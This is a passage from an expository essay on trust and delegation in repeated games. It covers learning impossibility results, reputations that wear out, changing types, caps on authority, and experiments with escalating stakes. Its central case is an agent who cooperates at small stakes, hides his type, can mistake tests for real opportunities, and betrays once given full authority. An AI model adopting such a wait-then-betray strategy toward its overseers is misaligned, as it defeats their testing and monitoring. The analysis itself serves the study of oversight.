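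The mistake loses her a gain of only 1 a period here, but the loss could be larger in other cases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which studies learning agents in unknown environments, makes the wider point that a player who does the best it can given its beliefs may never learn to act optimally among other players, even if those beliefs contain a grain of truth. It may never try the action that would have corrected them.

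### What has to happen at small stakes

Good behavior at small stakes justifies larger ones only if an agent who would betray the principal later might also betray her now. The smaller the chance of betrayal now, the longer she has to wait. To go from 90% to 99% sure that the agent is trustworthy, she needs evidence that raises the odds by a factor of 11. If untrustworthy agents betray her in one small-stake period out of ten, 23 good periods in a row are enough, but if they do so in one out of a hundred, she needs 239.

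This chance has to come from the agent's own reasons for acting early, not from a grain of truth or the principal's patience. He may have such a reason if the stake grows too slowly to reward waiting, if he dislikes behaving well, or if he mistakes a test for the real opportunity. If the principal has no such grounds to expect an early betrayal, she should judge his motives as she did on the first day, however good his record at small stakes.

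## When the principal's beliefs leave out the agent's strategy

A principal can learn to predict an agent only if her beliefs allow for the strategy he uses. She can't guarantee this by allowing for every strategy. Nachbar (1996) argues in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that for any method of forecasting the agent's next action, there is a strategy that always does what the method considers less likely, so the forecast is wrong by at least a half in every period.

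The principal's list of possible strategies must therefore leave some out. A clever agent chooses his strategy based on what he expects her to do, which depends on her list, so it is hard to be sure that the list includes his strategy.

### Two accounts and one audit

Suppose an agent steals from one of two accounts every month, and the principal has time to audit only one. She gains 1 if she audits the account he stole from and loses 1 if she audits the other. His payoffs are the reverse, and each sees afterwards what the other did. Game theorists call this matching pennies. In its only equilibrium, both sides choose an account at random, with equal probability, every month.

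In an example of Nachbar's, each side thinks the other has three possible strategies: always choose account A, always choose B, or toss a coin every month. Suppose each gives the coin a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each. With these beliefs, either side could learn to predict any of the three. But a side that learns will base its choices on what the other has done, and none of the three strategies does that. So neither side's best strategy is among the three that the other considers possible.

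Suppose both choose A in the first month, so she catches him. She now thinks there is a 60% chance he will steal from A again, so she audits A. He thinks there is a 60% chance she will audit A again, so he steals from B. She has now seen him use both accounts, so she is certain he tosses a coin. Every choice looks equally good to her, and she may as well keep auditing A. He sees this and keeps stealing from B.

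She misses every theft from the second month on and blames bad luck. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries, but she considers no other explanation.

### Why a longer list doesn't help

The problem isn't that three strategies are too few. In a later paper, Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, sets out three conditions on the strategies that the two sides consider possible:

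- Learnability: if both sides use strategies from these sets, each learns to forecast the other's next action accurately in almost every period.
- Consistency: each side has a strategy that is at least nearly a best reply to its own beliefs, and that the other side considers possible.
- Diversity: if one side might use some rule, the other might use a simple variation on it. And for every strategy that involves chance, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the first would take with at least some minimum probability.

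No beliefs satisfy all three conditions in the audit game. Suppose the principal follows a deterministic rule for choosing which account to audit. The agent could use the same rule to predict her choice and steal from the other account. Nachbar calls such a strategy the rule's evil twin. Diversity requires the evil twin to be on the principal's list, and learnability requires that she learn to predict it. But she would then stop following her rule, because she would expect to lose every month if she kept to it. So no deterministic rule on the agent's list can be a best reply to the principal's beliefs.

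Allowing randomized strategies doesn't solve this problem. A randomized strategy is a best reply only if every action it might take is also a best reply. The deterministic version that diversity requires would then be a best reply too, which contradicts the argument above.

Adding more complicated strategies to the beliefs makes the best reply even more complicated. If each side believes that the other remembers only the last five months, a best reply will need a longer memory. Nachbar remarks of a similar case that it is as though each player were sure of being more sophisticated than the other.

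The theorem covers matching pennies and many coordination games, however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, it covers every game in which neither side has an action that is never worse than its alternatives. The basic delegation game is in neither group. In a single period, an agent with x above z never does worse by betraying the principal, and the principal can guarantee herself zero by not delegating. The theorem therefore applies more to how a principal monitors an agent than to whether she should trust him.

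It also doesn't prove that prediction will fail. Two sides may happen to start with beliefs that fit each other, as they do in an equilibrium, but allowing for many possibilities doesn't ensure this.

### When neither side knows the other's exact payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reach a stronger conclusion for games with uncertain payoffs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise the argument for matching pennies with a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, added to each player's payoffs.

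Suppose that catching a theft from account A is worth 1.03 to the principal instead of 1, that the agent doesn't know this, and that the principal cares only about the current month. She is indifferent between the accounts only if she thinks the probability of a theft from A is exactly 2/4.03, or about 0.496. At any other forecast, one account is strictly better for her. The chance that her forecast equals that number is zero, so neither she nor the agent ever has a reason to choose at random.

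If the agent could predict which account the principal would audit, he would steal from the other one, but if she could predict that, she would audit the account he chose. They can't both predict accurately while both acting in their own interest. Foster and Young conclude that no learning rule would solve the problem. Each side learns from the other's actions and may change plans in response, which would make the other's forecast wrong. The forecasts are therefore substantially wrong in a positive fraction of periods.

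This result is a problem only for games in which each side wants to be unpredictable. If an agent has x = 5 and would gain 10 by cooperating forever, a change of 0.03 in his payoffs does not change what he does, so a principal could still learn to predict him.

### Predicting only what a sensible agent would do

An evil twin may hurt himself as well as his victim. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, uses this to answer Nachbar. Suppose two partners each choose one of two jobs every day. If they choose the same job, both get nothing. If they choose different jobs, they get 2 each under the better division of work and 1 each under the other. The evil twin of a partner who always does the first job always does it too. Both then get nothing, so the twin wouldn't keep doing this if he were responding sensibly to what he had learned.

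Norman argues that players need to be able to learn only the paths that near-best replies would produce. If they can do this and they play near-best replies, their play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium. This weaker requirement is compatible with diverse beliefs in many coordination games. In some of them, for example, it is enough for both players to start with a uniform prior over all strategies whose memory is limited but long enough.

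The players have to know the memory limit, however. Suppose an agent remembers only the last twelve periods. If the stake never changes and both sides always cooperate, every period after the twelfth looks the same to him, so he can't be waiting for the hundredth to do something new. Without a known limit, he could do something new at any time.

Norman's reply works best in coordination games, where the principal needs it least because the agent gains from being understood. In matching pennies, the agent benefits from the strategy that defeats the principal, and Norman's own theorem shows that this conflict remains, at least when the players are impatient. The reply also assumes that the agent responds sensibly to his beliefs, so it doesn't protect the principal from an agent who follows a faulty rule or whose aims she has misunderstood.

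### Settling for nearly optimal

One might instead weaken the requirements on the players' forecasts or on their choices. Weakening the forecasting requirement helps very little, because Nachbar's proof requires only that, with high probability, there is some period after which a player can forecast the next stretch of play well.

Whether it helps to let players be only nearly optimal depends on when they have to be so. Suppose the principal is 98% sure that the agent tosses a coin, and thinks there is a 1% chance each that he always steals from A or always steals from B. She expects to give up less than 0.02 a month by tossing a coin herself, so at the outset this is nearly a best reply. But if he steals from A ten times in a row, she will be 91% sure that he always does. She would then expect to give up about 0.91 a month by tossing a coin, and would be unlikely to continue.

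A strategy is uniformly near-optimal if it remains nearly optimal after every record the player considers possible. Nachbar shows that the conflict remains even if players only have to play uniformly near-optimal strategies and may randomise. Requiring near-optimality only at the start would avoid the conflict, but it would describe a player who ignores what she learns.

Norman reports a more promising result by Noguchi, for players who respond smoothly to their beliefs. When the two accounts looked almost equally good to audit, such a principal would audit each about half the time, instead of always choosing the one that was better by 0.01. Noguchi shows that, under a further condition on complexity, some priors lead such players to converge to an approximate equilibrium even when their payoffs are slightly uncertain. But whoever chooses the priors has to anticipate that the other side will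 be searching for hypotheses and testing them.

Even players who learn to predict each other may never reach an exact equilibrium, as Levy's six-player game shows. Norman notes that this result depends on how one measures the distance between two courses of play. Convergence to an exact equilibrium is possible under measures that give little weight to the distant future. A principal who discounts the future has little reason to want a stronger form of convergence.

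### A set of strategies that contains its own best replies

These answers set a weaker goal for learning. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) instead try to build a large set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that same set.

Kalai and Lehrer already gave a small example in which both sides' beliefs can contain a grain of truth. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting in any one period, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other side seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. This strategy is of the same kind that each side expects from the other.

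The example no longer holds if the set of strategies also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last action. Returning to cooperation after a defection can be beneficial against tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the original set cooperates again after a defection.

For larger sets, the principal faces an endless regress, because to find her best reply she must simulate the agent, who is simulating her. Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about computer programs. A player asks whether a program will output 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

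The program may itself consult the oracle. For example, a program could ask the oracle which of two outputs the program is more likely to give, and then give the other. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer with equal probability. The program then gives each output half the time, which means neither output is more likely and the oracle's answer is not wrong.

The set consists of every strategy a program can carry out with access to coin tosses and the oracle. This includes every strategy an ordinary program can carry out. A belief that spreads weight over the whole set is equivalent to a strategy in the set. A best reply to that belief is also in the set, because a program can use the oracle to find which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. Each side can therefore give some weight to the strategy the other actually uses.

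No ordinary program can answer every question as a reflective oracle would, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can make successive guesses that get arbitrarily close to the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

Wyeth and colleagues explain how this avoids the two impossibility results. The set violates the last part of Nachbar's diversity condition. One strategy in it goes through a list of all programs, queries the oracle in period t about what program t would do, and does the opposite. This strategy eventually contradicts every deterministic program, so no deterministic strategy in the set always chooses actions that this one might take.

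Foster and Young's argument fails because payoffs must be numbers a program can compute, so they can't be drawn at random from a continuous range. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions in matching pennies exactly equal in value.

### What convergence still requires

The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know what game they are in. Wyeth and colleagues say it didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns repeated games with known payoffs. They supply the missing proof that, in any such game a program can describe, Bayesian players come to play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium.

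If the game is unknown, a grain of truth isn't enough, because a cautious player may never test a mistaken fear. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each player is using a nearly best reply approaches 1.

A principal who did this would sometimes grant full authority because the hypothesis she happened to pick implied that it was safe. The guarantee concerns the long run and doesn't limit her losses along the way. Leike and colleagues point out that in some environments one wrong action can cause a permanent loss.

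A very long list can also leave the principal open to many surprises. Suppose she halves a program's prior weight for every extra bit of its length. A deterministic strategy that takes 1,000 bits to write down could then surprise her up to 1,000 times, by the counting argument from the previous section.

The hardest assumption to defend is that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say they can't see how to justify this for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Their mathematical result shows that a rich set of strategies can contain a grain of truth, but it doesn't show how a principal should write her list.

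### An agent who isn't on the list

Models of delegation usually avoid the problem by assuming an equilibrium, in which the principal's beliefs include the agent's strategy. Nachbar distinguishes learning within an equilibrium from learning meant to explain how players reach one. If the players don't already know how each type behaves, a version of the impossibility theorem applies again.

A real principal has to write the list of possible types herself. Suppose she considers only two, a trustworthy agent who cooperates 99% of the time and an untrustworthy one who cooperates 80% of the time, whatever the stake. She starts with even odds, sets a stake of 0.1 for 30 periods, and then grants full authority whenever she is at least 90% sure that he will cooperate, which is the right threshold when g = 1 and l = 9. But the actual agent is a third type, who always cooperates at the small stake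 and always betrays her at the full one.

| Record so far | Probability that he is trustworthy | Her forecast that he will cooperate next time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 good periods at the small stake | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Then one betrayal at the full stake | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Then a second | 59.9% | 91.4% |
| Then a third | 7.0% | 81.3% |

The principal earns 3 in the first 30 periods, then grants full authority three times and loses 27. Bayes' rule only compares the types on her list with each other. At the small stake, the trustworthy type fits what she sees better, so she becomes almost certain the agent is trustworthy. She is then so confident that she takes the first two betrayals for rare lapses.

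If she now puts him back on the small stake until her forecast recovers, she will grant full authority again after 13 good periods, and he will betray her again. This repeats about once every fifteen periods. In each cycle, she earns 1.4 at the small stake and loses 9 at the full one. More experience doesn't help, because 14 good periods and one betrayal are about equally likely under either of the two types she considers possible, so her belief keeps moving between them.

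Suppose she had given the third type a prior probability of 1% and divided the rest equally between the other two. After 30 good periods, she would still think he was 96% likely to cooperate at the full stake, and would grant full authority. But after one betrayal, she would be 73% sure that he was the third type, and she would stop. If the prior were one in ten thousand, she would stop after the second betrayal.

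She could also discover that her list was wrong without having thought of the third type. Both types on the list behave the same way at every stake, so the size of the stake should not affect when betrayals happen. If three betrayals were scattered at random over 33 periods, the chance that all of them would fall in the three periods with the full stake is 1 in 5,456. A principal who noticed this should throw out her list, whatever probabilities Bayes' rule gives for the types on it. Nachbar mentions a later model by Foster and Young in which players abandon their beliefs in this way. But she can't make this check until she has seen betrayals, and this agent doesn't betray her until she has granted him full authority.

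## When the agent or the environment changes

A principal with an accurate list of the agent's possible strategies can still make mistakes if the agent, his temptations or the conditions he works in change after she comes to trust him. Even if the agent's type is fixed, his good reputation may not last.

### What a reputation is worth to a patient agent

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a lower limit on what a reputation earns a long-lived player. Suppose an agent deals with a new principal each period, and every principal sees some chance that he is committed to a particular action. Let b be what he earns by taking that action when the principal expects it, and w the least he can earn while taking it. If he copies the committed type, there are at most k periods in which a principal is too doubtful to respond as he would like, by the counting argument given earlier. In any equilibrium,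 his average payoff per period is therefore at least

dᵏ × b + (1 − dᵏ) × w.

The number k depends on the principals' initial belief but not on d, so the limit approaches b as the agent becomes more patient. They proved this result in 1989 for principals who can see what the agent does, and in 1992 they proved a similar one for principals who see only a noisy signal of it.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, illustrate the later result with a game that has these payoffs in each period:

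| | Principal trusts him | Principal does not trust him |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | Agent 2, principal 3 | Agent 0, principal 2 |
| Agent shirks | Agent 3, principal 0 | Agent 1, principal 1 |

The principals see only whether the result is good or bad. Suppose it is good 80% of the time if the agent works and 20% if he shirks. If everyone knew he was an ordinary agent, he could get at most about 1.67 a period in any equilibrium, because the principals would sometimes have to punish him for bad luck. If they see any chance that he is committed to working, a patient enough agent gets almost 2 a period in every equilibrium.

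### Why the reputation wears out

Cripps and colleagues prove that this advantage is temporary. In every equilibrium, if the agent is ordinary, the principals eventually become almost certain of it.

The principals' belief that an ordinary agent is committed must settle in the long run, because it is a bounded martingale. Suppose it settled above zero. New results would no longer change it, so the principals would have to expect an ordinary agent to work as reliably as a committed one. They would then trust him whatever the latest result was. Knowing this, he would shirk because he had nothing to lose, and their expectation would be wrong. The belief can therefore settle only at zero.

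A single lapse barely changes the principals' belief that the agent is committed. Suppose they are 90% sure that he is, and expect an ordinary agent to work 95% of the time. One bad result lowers the 90% to 88.7%. Shirking also gives the agent an extra payoff of 1 today, so he is tempted. But if he keeps shirking one period in twenty, the principals will be 90% sure that he is not committed after roughly 1,600 periods.

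The proof requires that every result be possible whatever the agent does. If the principals could see his actions, a single lapse would expose him, and the fear of exposure could keep him working forever. The proof also requires that a committed agent behave differently from how an ordinary agent would in a one-period equilibrium.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result. They fix the initial belief and ask how patient the agent must be, while Cripps and colleagues fix his patience and let the relationship continue. As the belief falls, the agent needs more patience, until he needs more than he has. In Mailath and Samuelson's earlier example, an initial belief of one in a thousand guarantees a firm with d = 0.99 about 1.83 a period. By the same formula, a belief of one in 10³⁰ would guarantee only 0.74, which is less than the firm could earn without a reputation. Fudenberg and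 Levine's limit also applies to payoffs as valued at the start, when losses in the distant future count for little.

Later principals may be worse off. Under a technical assumption, Cripps and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which an ordinary agent very probably ends up shirking in every period, with no principal trusting him. A principal at that stage gets 1, while an early one gets close to 3. The result can also hold for a single long-lived principal. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) covers the case where the agent can't tell what the principal thinks of him.

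Raising the agent's authority more slowly doesn't solve this problem, because the damage comes after the principal has learned to trust him. The remedy is to keep monitoring him, preferably more accurately, since a lapse hurts a well-regarded agent least when the principal can blame it on luck.

### When a different agent may have taken over

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs something to keep renewing doubt about types. One source of renewed doubt is the possibility that the agent has changed without the principal noticing.

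In *Your Reputation is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like to Be*, Mailath and Samuelson study a firm whose customers can't see its effort and learn only how well its product works for them. An inept firm, which never makes the effort, may replace a competent one at any time. The competent firm therefore works hard to convince customers that it is not inept, instead of pretending to be committed to hard work.

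With the percentages from the game above, a bad result is four times as likely from an inept firm as from a competent one that works hard. If types never change and customers are 99.99% sure that the firm is competent, a bad result only lowers their confidence to 99.96%, so the firm has little reason to work hard. If the chance of replacement keeps their confidence from rising above 99%, a bad result lowers it to about 96%. The firm then has a reason to keep working hard, because its results continue to affect customers' confidence.

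*Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2001) uses changing types to explain why some governments keep their promises for years and then suddenly default or freeze bank accounts. In the model, households decide whether to produce, and the government then taxes their output or confiscates it. A good government always taxes at a fixed rate, while a bad one can choose to tax or confiscate. Suppose production costs a household 9, the output is worth 12.5 and the tax is 20%. The household gains 1 if the government only taxes it and loses 9 if the government confiscates everything, so it produces only if it believes the chance of confiscation is at most 10%. A bad government gets five times as much from confiscation as from the tax.

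If types never change and d is 0.9, a bad government imitates a good one forever, and every household produces. Phelan shows that if each type instead turns into the other with probability 1% a period, the bad government confiscates at random. If it never confiscated, households would keep producing after a confiscation, so it could confiscate without being punished. If it always confiscated, a single period of restraint would convince households that it was almost certainly good, so it would want to show restraint.

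Phelan's equations give the following path for these numbers:

| Good periods since the last confiscation | Probability that the government is good | Share of households that produce | Chance that a bad government confiscates now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 51% | 11% |
| 10 | 17% | 74% | 12% |
| 20 | 56% | 95% | 23% |
| 25 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

Trust takes 25 good periods to recover fully. Households face a 10% chance of confiscation in each period, so only about 7% of recoveries are completed. A bad government that reaches full trust confiscates immediately.

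The random betrayals occur if there is any chance of a change, however small. But the result covers only equilibria in which behaviour depends on history only through the current belief. Phelan describes another equilibrium in which nobody produces for a while and the government then never confiscates, because a confiscation would restart the waiting period.

After a betrayal in this model, households withdraw most of their trust and restore it gradually. Withdrawing trust can also remove the agent's reason to improve. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) shows that an agent with a bad reputation may reasonably choose not to improve it, because others are unlikely to find out, even though the same agent would do everything it could to protect a good one. A principal who takes authority back should therefore leave the agent some work that she can observe, unless she means to end the relationship.

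Replacement also lets the agent rebuild a reputation after any setback. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (2012), Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson derive lower limits on the agent's payoff, both at the start and after any history that could occur. Both limits are close to what he would earn by committing to his best action if he is patient enough, replacement is rare enough and the principal allows for enough types.

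The counting argument suggests why. Suppose a new agent arrives with probability 1% each period, and one new agent in ten is committed to cooperating. However bad the record is, there is at least a one in a thousand chance that a committed agent has just arrived. If the present agent behaves like a committed one for the next 100 periods, there can be at most 11 periods in which the principal gives cooperation a chance of 50% or less. If types were fixed, the limit from the same starting belief would be nine. The possibility of further replacements adds about one such period every 69 periods, so the agent gets nearly the full benefit only if replacement is rare compared with how far ahead he looks. Replacement is rare in this sense when the two sides meet very often, because the agent is then unlikely to be replaced between one meeting and the next.

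### A ceiling on trust

If an agent's type can change, that also limits how much a principal can trust it. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published model.

Suppose the agent's type changes with probability c each period, and the new type is trustworthy with probability p. If the principal ends a period with probability R that he is trustworthy, she starts the next one with

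(1 − c) × R + c × p.

Since R can't be more than 1, this is never more than

1 − c × (1 − p).

With c = 0.02 and p = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.99. The ceiling is the same in Phelan's model, where a good government has a 1% chance of turning bad each period.

If betrayal on a task would lose the principal 200 times what cooperation would gain her, the single-period rule requires her to be about 99.5% sure of cooperation before she delegates it. If an untrustworthy agent would certainly betray her, she will never delegate this task, however long his record gets. The same is true of any task where the loss l is more than 99 times the gain g. She could delegate the first task only if she expected an untrustworthy agent to cooperate more than about half the time, perhaps because he was waiting for a bigger chance to betray her.

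Increasing authority more slowly makes changes in the agent or its environment a bigger problem, because old evidence loses its value. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, the stake takes about 83 units of time to reach its maximum. If the agent's type had a 2% chance of changing in each unit, the chance of at least one change during that time would be 81%.

The principal's trust also falls when she has nothing to observe. If her probability that the agent is trustworthy starts at 0.99 and she gives him no work for ten periods, it falls to 0.90, barely enough to delegate an ordinary task with l = 9 and g = 1. Continued monitoring prevents this decline but can't raise the ceiling on her trust, because the agent may have changed since she last checked. To raise it, she has to test him immediately before the task. In this example, a disguised test is enough if it catches at least 51% of untrustworthy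 agents. Otherwise, she should limit his authority by keeping the most dangerous tasks to herself.

The ceiling disappears if the principal learns of each change when it happens, as she would if a new manager took over a department. She then has to judge the new agent from scratch.

### When more authority means more temptation

The basic model assumes that the agent's temptation grows in proportion to the stake, but it may grow faster. A treasurer who controls all of the accounts instead of just one can take more and also hide what he has taken.

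Suppose that cooperation pays the agent z × a at stake a, but betrayal pays x × a². (This example too is only an illustration.) At a constant stake, cooperating forever is worth z × a/(1 − d), so he stays loyal only while

a ≤ z / ((1 − d) × x).

With z = 0.5, x = 1 and d = 0.9, the limit is a stake of 5 (stakes can now exceed 1). At a stake of 4, the agent can get 20 by cooperating forever or 16 by betraying the principal. At a stake of 6, he can get 30 by cooperating forever or 36 by betraying. His type is the same in both cases, but a perfect record at stakes below 5 would accurately predict his behavior only at those stakes.

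The principal needs to cap the agent's authority here, because increasing it more slowly doesn't raise the limit. If g = 1 and l = 9, keeping the stake at 5 is worth 50 to her, and raising it to 6 would lose her 54. The agent is exactly indifferent at 5, so in practice she should stay a little below it. She could also reward him more for cooperating, since doubling z doubles the limit. Or she could divide a stake of 10 equally between two such agents, who would both be loyal at 5, provided they didn't collude against her.

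Slower growth does help if the principal wants to expose agents who would betray her later. When temptation is proportional to the stake and d is 0.9, even the most tempted agent prefers to wait if the stake grows by more than 11.1% a period. When temptation grows with the square of the stake, he prefers to wait if growth exceeds 5.4%. He gains more by waiting in the second case, so the principal has to raise the stake about half as fast to expose him.

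Temptation can also come from outside the relationship. Suppose there is a 1% chance each period that someone offers the agent a bribe too large to refuse. Even if the principal knows his type, she can be at most 99% sure that he will cooperate, so she should again cap his authority at tasks where l is no more than 99 times g.

### When both sides know the last period

An agent who cooperates only to gain future benefits will betray the principal in the last period, so cooperation can unravel back to the first period, as in the chain-store paradox. Phelan notes that even when a small doubt about the agent's type prevents this, bad outcomes can still occur towards the end.

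A principal who can commit to a schedule can reduce the damage by ending small. Take an agent with x = 5, z = 1 and d = 0.9. He is willing to wait for the last period as long as the stake doesn't shrink by more than about 11% a period. If the principal keeps the full stake until the end, he betrays her then and she loses 9. If she instead reduces the stake by 11% in each of the last six periods, it is only about 0.49 when he betrays her. She then loses 4.4 in the last period, plus 1.4 in earnings that she gave up earlier, for a total of about 5.9. Reducing it for longer would give up more than it saved. (These figures ignore her own discounting over the last few periods.)

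But she has to keep her promise to delegate in the last period. If the agent expected her to withdraw the last stake, he would betray her one period earlier, and if she withdrew that stake too, he would betray her earlier still. If a court would enforce it, a promised bonus of 4, payable after the last period if he has behaved well, would keep him honest at the full stake, but it would leave her with a loss of 3 in that period.

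Another option is to keep the agent uncertain about when the relationship will end. If it ends with the same probability each period, the agent stays loyal at a constant stake as long as this probability is no more than about 11%. So when a principal wants to withdraw an agent's authority, the agent will behave better beforehand if it can't predict the date.

### When only the agent can see how things have changed

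The right decision may also change over time in a way that only the agent sees. *Dynamic delegation with a persistent state* (Chen, 2022) studies a company whose headquarters allocates resources to a division. The division's manager can see its profitability, which changes slowly. Headquarters wants the allocation to match profitability, but the manager always wants more resources. Profits arrive too late for headquarters to use them to check the manager's reports.

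Headquarters can commit to a rule that bases the agent's budget on his reports. To keep him honest, the rule must give him the same total budget over time whatever he reports, so his reports can affect only when he receives it. A record of apparently accurate reports can't earn him a larger total.

In a two-period example of Chen's, the state of the division, s, starts as a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 and then changes by another such number. The ideal allocation is eˢ. If the first state is 0, the ideal allocation is 1 now and is expected to be 1.65 next period. If the first state is 1, these figures rise to 2.72 and 4.48. The best rule allocates 1.86 now and 2.51 later if the first state is 0, but 1.30 now and 3.07 later if it is 1. So headquarters reduces the manager's current allocation after good news, because the news raises his future needs more than his current ones and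 his total can't change. Chen explains that this is the most efficient use of what the manager knows, though it might look like a punishment or a loss of trust.

The second allocation doesn't depend on what the manager reports in the second period, since he would simply ask for more. In a longer contract with a fixed end, his influence fades as the deadline approaches. Headquarters could therefore give his reports less and less weight even if it were learning nothing about his honesty.

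Chen also finds that the principal's expected future loss rises over time. In the simplest case, the ideal allocation is the state itself, the state drifts at random with variance 1 per unit of time, and the contract has no fixed end. Headquarters then does best to ignore the reports and keep the allocation constant, so the expected squared error grows from zero to 10 after ten units of time and 100 after a hundred. If the state instead tends to return to a normal level, the manager's reports become useful, because headquarters can give him more when he needs it now and less later.

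Increasing the manager's authority more slowly wouldn't help, since the problem gets worse with time whatever his type. Headquarters needs to check the state for itself. In the simplest case, a check costs 8 and reveals the current state exactly. Checking every k units of time leaves an average squared error of k/2 and costs 8/k per unit of time. The total is lowest when k is 4, so headquarters should check every four units of time for as long as the manager holds the job, even if all his past reports were accurate.

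## Experiments on starting small

The theory assumes that principals and agents can work out each other's incentives. Several experimenters have tested this by paying students to play short versions of the games. Untrustworthy players tend to behave well while they wait for larger stakes, but rarely continue once the stakes are large.

### Agents who wait for larger stakes

*Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov and Giritligil, 2021) reports the experiment closest to delegation. In each of three periods, a principal decides whether to hire an agent. If she does, a computer picks green or blue with equal probability and shows its pick to the agent, who then chooses a colour. For each unit staked, the principal gains 10 tokens if the agent matches the computer and loses 20 if he doesn't. A good agent has the same payoffs as the principal. A bad agent gains 10 from choosing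 blue and loses 20 from choosing green, whatever the computer picked. The principal sees both colours afterwards, and if she stops hiring the agent, the game ends.

In each of the four sessions, 20 participants, half of them principals, played 15 games with changing partners. Everyone knew that only one agent in ten was good. The stakes stayed equal in one session and doubled, tripled or quadrupled each period in the other three. As in the language-model experiment described earlier, the experimenters assigned the types, so they knew which agents were bad.

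When the computer picks green, a bad agent can betray the principal by choosing blue. He then gains 10 instead of losing 20, so by the earlier formula the critical growth factor is 30/10 = 3. If the stake grows faster than this and he expects her to rehire him, he should wait. The table shows how often bad agents chose green in the first period when green was correct:

| Growth of the stake per period | Predicted | Observed | Probability that an agent who did this was good |
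|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 53% |
| Doubles | 22% | 32% | 26% |
| Triples | 89% | 49% | 18% |
| Quadruples | 89% | 81% | 12% |

(The last column applies Bayes' rule to the observed frequencies.) Bad agents held back more often when the stakes grew faster, but when the stakes tripled they did so far less often than predicted. None of them chose green in the last period, so they had held back earlier only to protect their reputations.

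Baghirov and Giritligil estimated the principals' payoffs by simulating games from the strategies they had collected. Principals did significantly better with doubling or quadrupling stakes than with equal ones. In theory tripling is best, but its advantage was significant only after they excluded participants with extreme attitudes to risk. The predicted differences are small. On a scale where a good agent hired throughout earns the principal 0.33, she should expect about 0.02 if the stakes triple and −0.03 if they stay equal. The simulations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they produced about 1,000 observations for each schedule from the choices of only 20 people.

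### What principals inferred from good behaviour

The principals also reported how likely they thought their agent was to be good. After he had correctly chosen green in the first period, their average estimate was 43%, and there was no sign that they trusted him less when the stakes rose faster. That estimate was slightly too low when the stakes were equal and far too high when they quadrupled. In the last period, a principal expects to profit from hiring only if she thinks the chance that the agent is good is at least one third.

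The principals therefore seem to have ignored how much the agent had to gain by pretending. But Baghirov and Giritligil didn't pay participants for accurate answers, so some may have answered carelessly.

When the stakes tripled, some bad agents went further and chose green in the first period even though the computer had picked blue. They did this in 16 of 72 cases, at a cost to both themselves and the principal. No good agent chose the wrong colour, so this should have exposed them as bad. Yet principals gave these agents, on average, a 49% chance of being good.

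The principals also forgave open betrayal, rehiring the agent 65% of the time after he had chosen blue when green was correct, which only a bad agent would do. Hiring a bad agent loses 5 tokens per unit of stake on average, since blue is correct only half the time. Baghirov and Giritligil suggest that some principals liked the gamble and that others thought blue was more likely to be correct after a round in which green was. But the second belief justifies rehiring only if the principal puts the chance of blue above two thirds, and at most 35% of participants reported a belief that strong. If agents expected forgiveness, that may also explain why so many betrayed the principal immediately when the stakes tripled.

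### When both sides can betray

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied pairs of players who doubt each other. They had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play 1,100 games, each consisting of two prisoner's dilemmas in a row with the same partner. In each dilemma, a player either takes x tokens for himself or gives his partner 3x. The two values of x always added up to 10, and the computer chose the split. Players changed partners after every game.

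Andreoni and Samuelson assume that players differ in how likely their partner must be to cooperate before they want to cooperate too. This threshold is a hidden type, so the experimenters had to infer it from how people played. One participant cooperated in all 40 decisions, nobody defected in all 40, and everyone else did some of each.

If most of the stakes come in the second period, a player has more reason to cooperate in the first, because this may persuade his partner to cooperate later. The main results were as follows:

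| Share of the stakes in the second period | Cooperation in the first period | Cooperation in the second period | Tokens earned by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | no stakes | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 1 | no stakes | 10% | 24.2 |

A pair would earn 20 by always defecting and 60 by always cooperating. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that payoffs are highest when about 65% of the stakes come in the second period. Starting small therefore helps, unless the first stakes are so small that early cooperation produces almost nothing.

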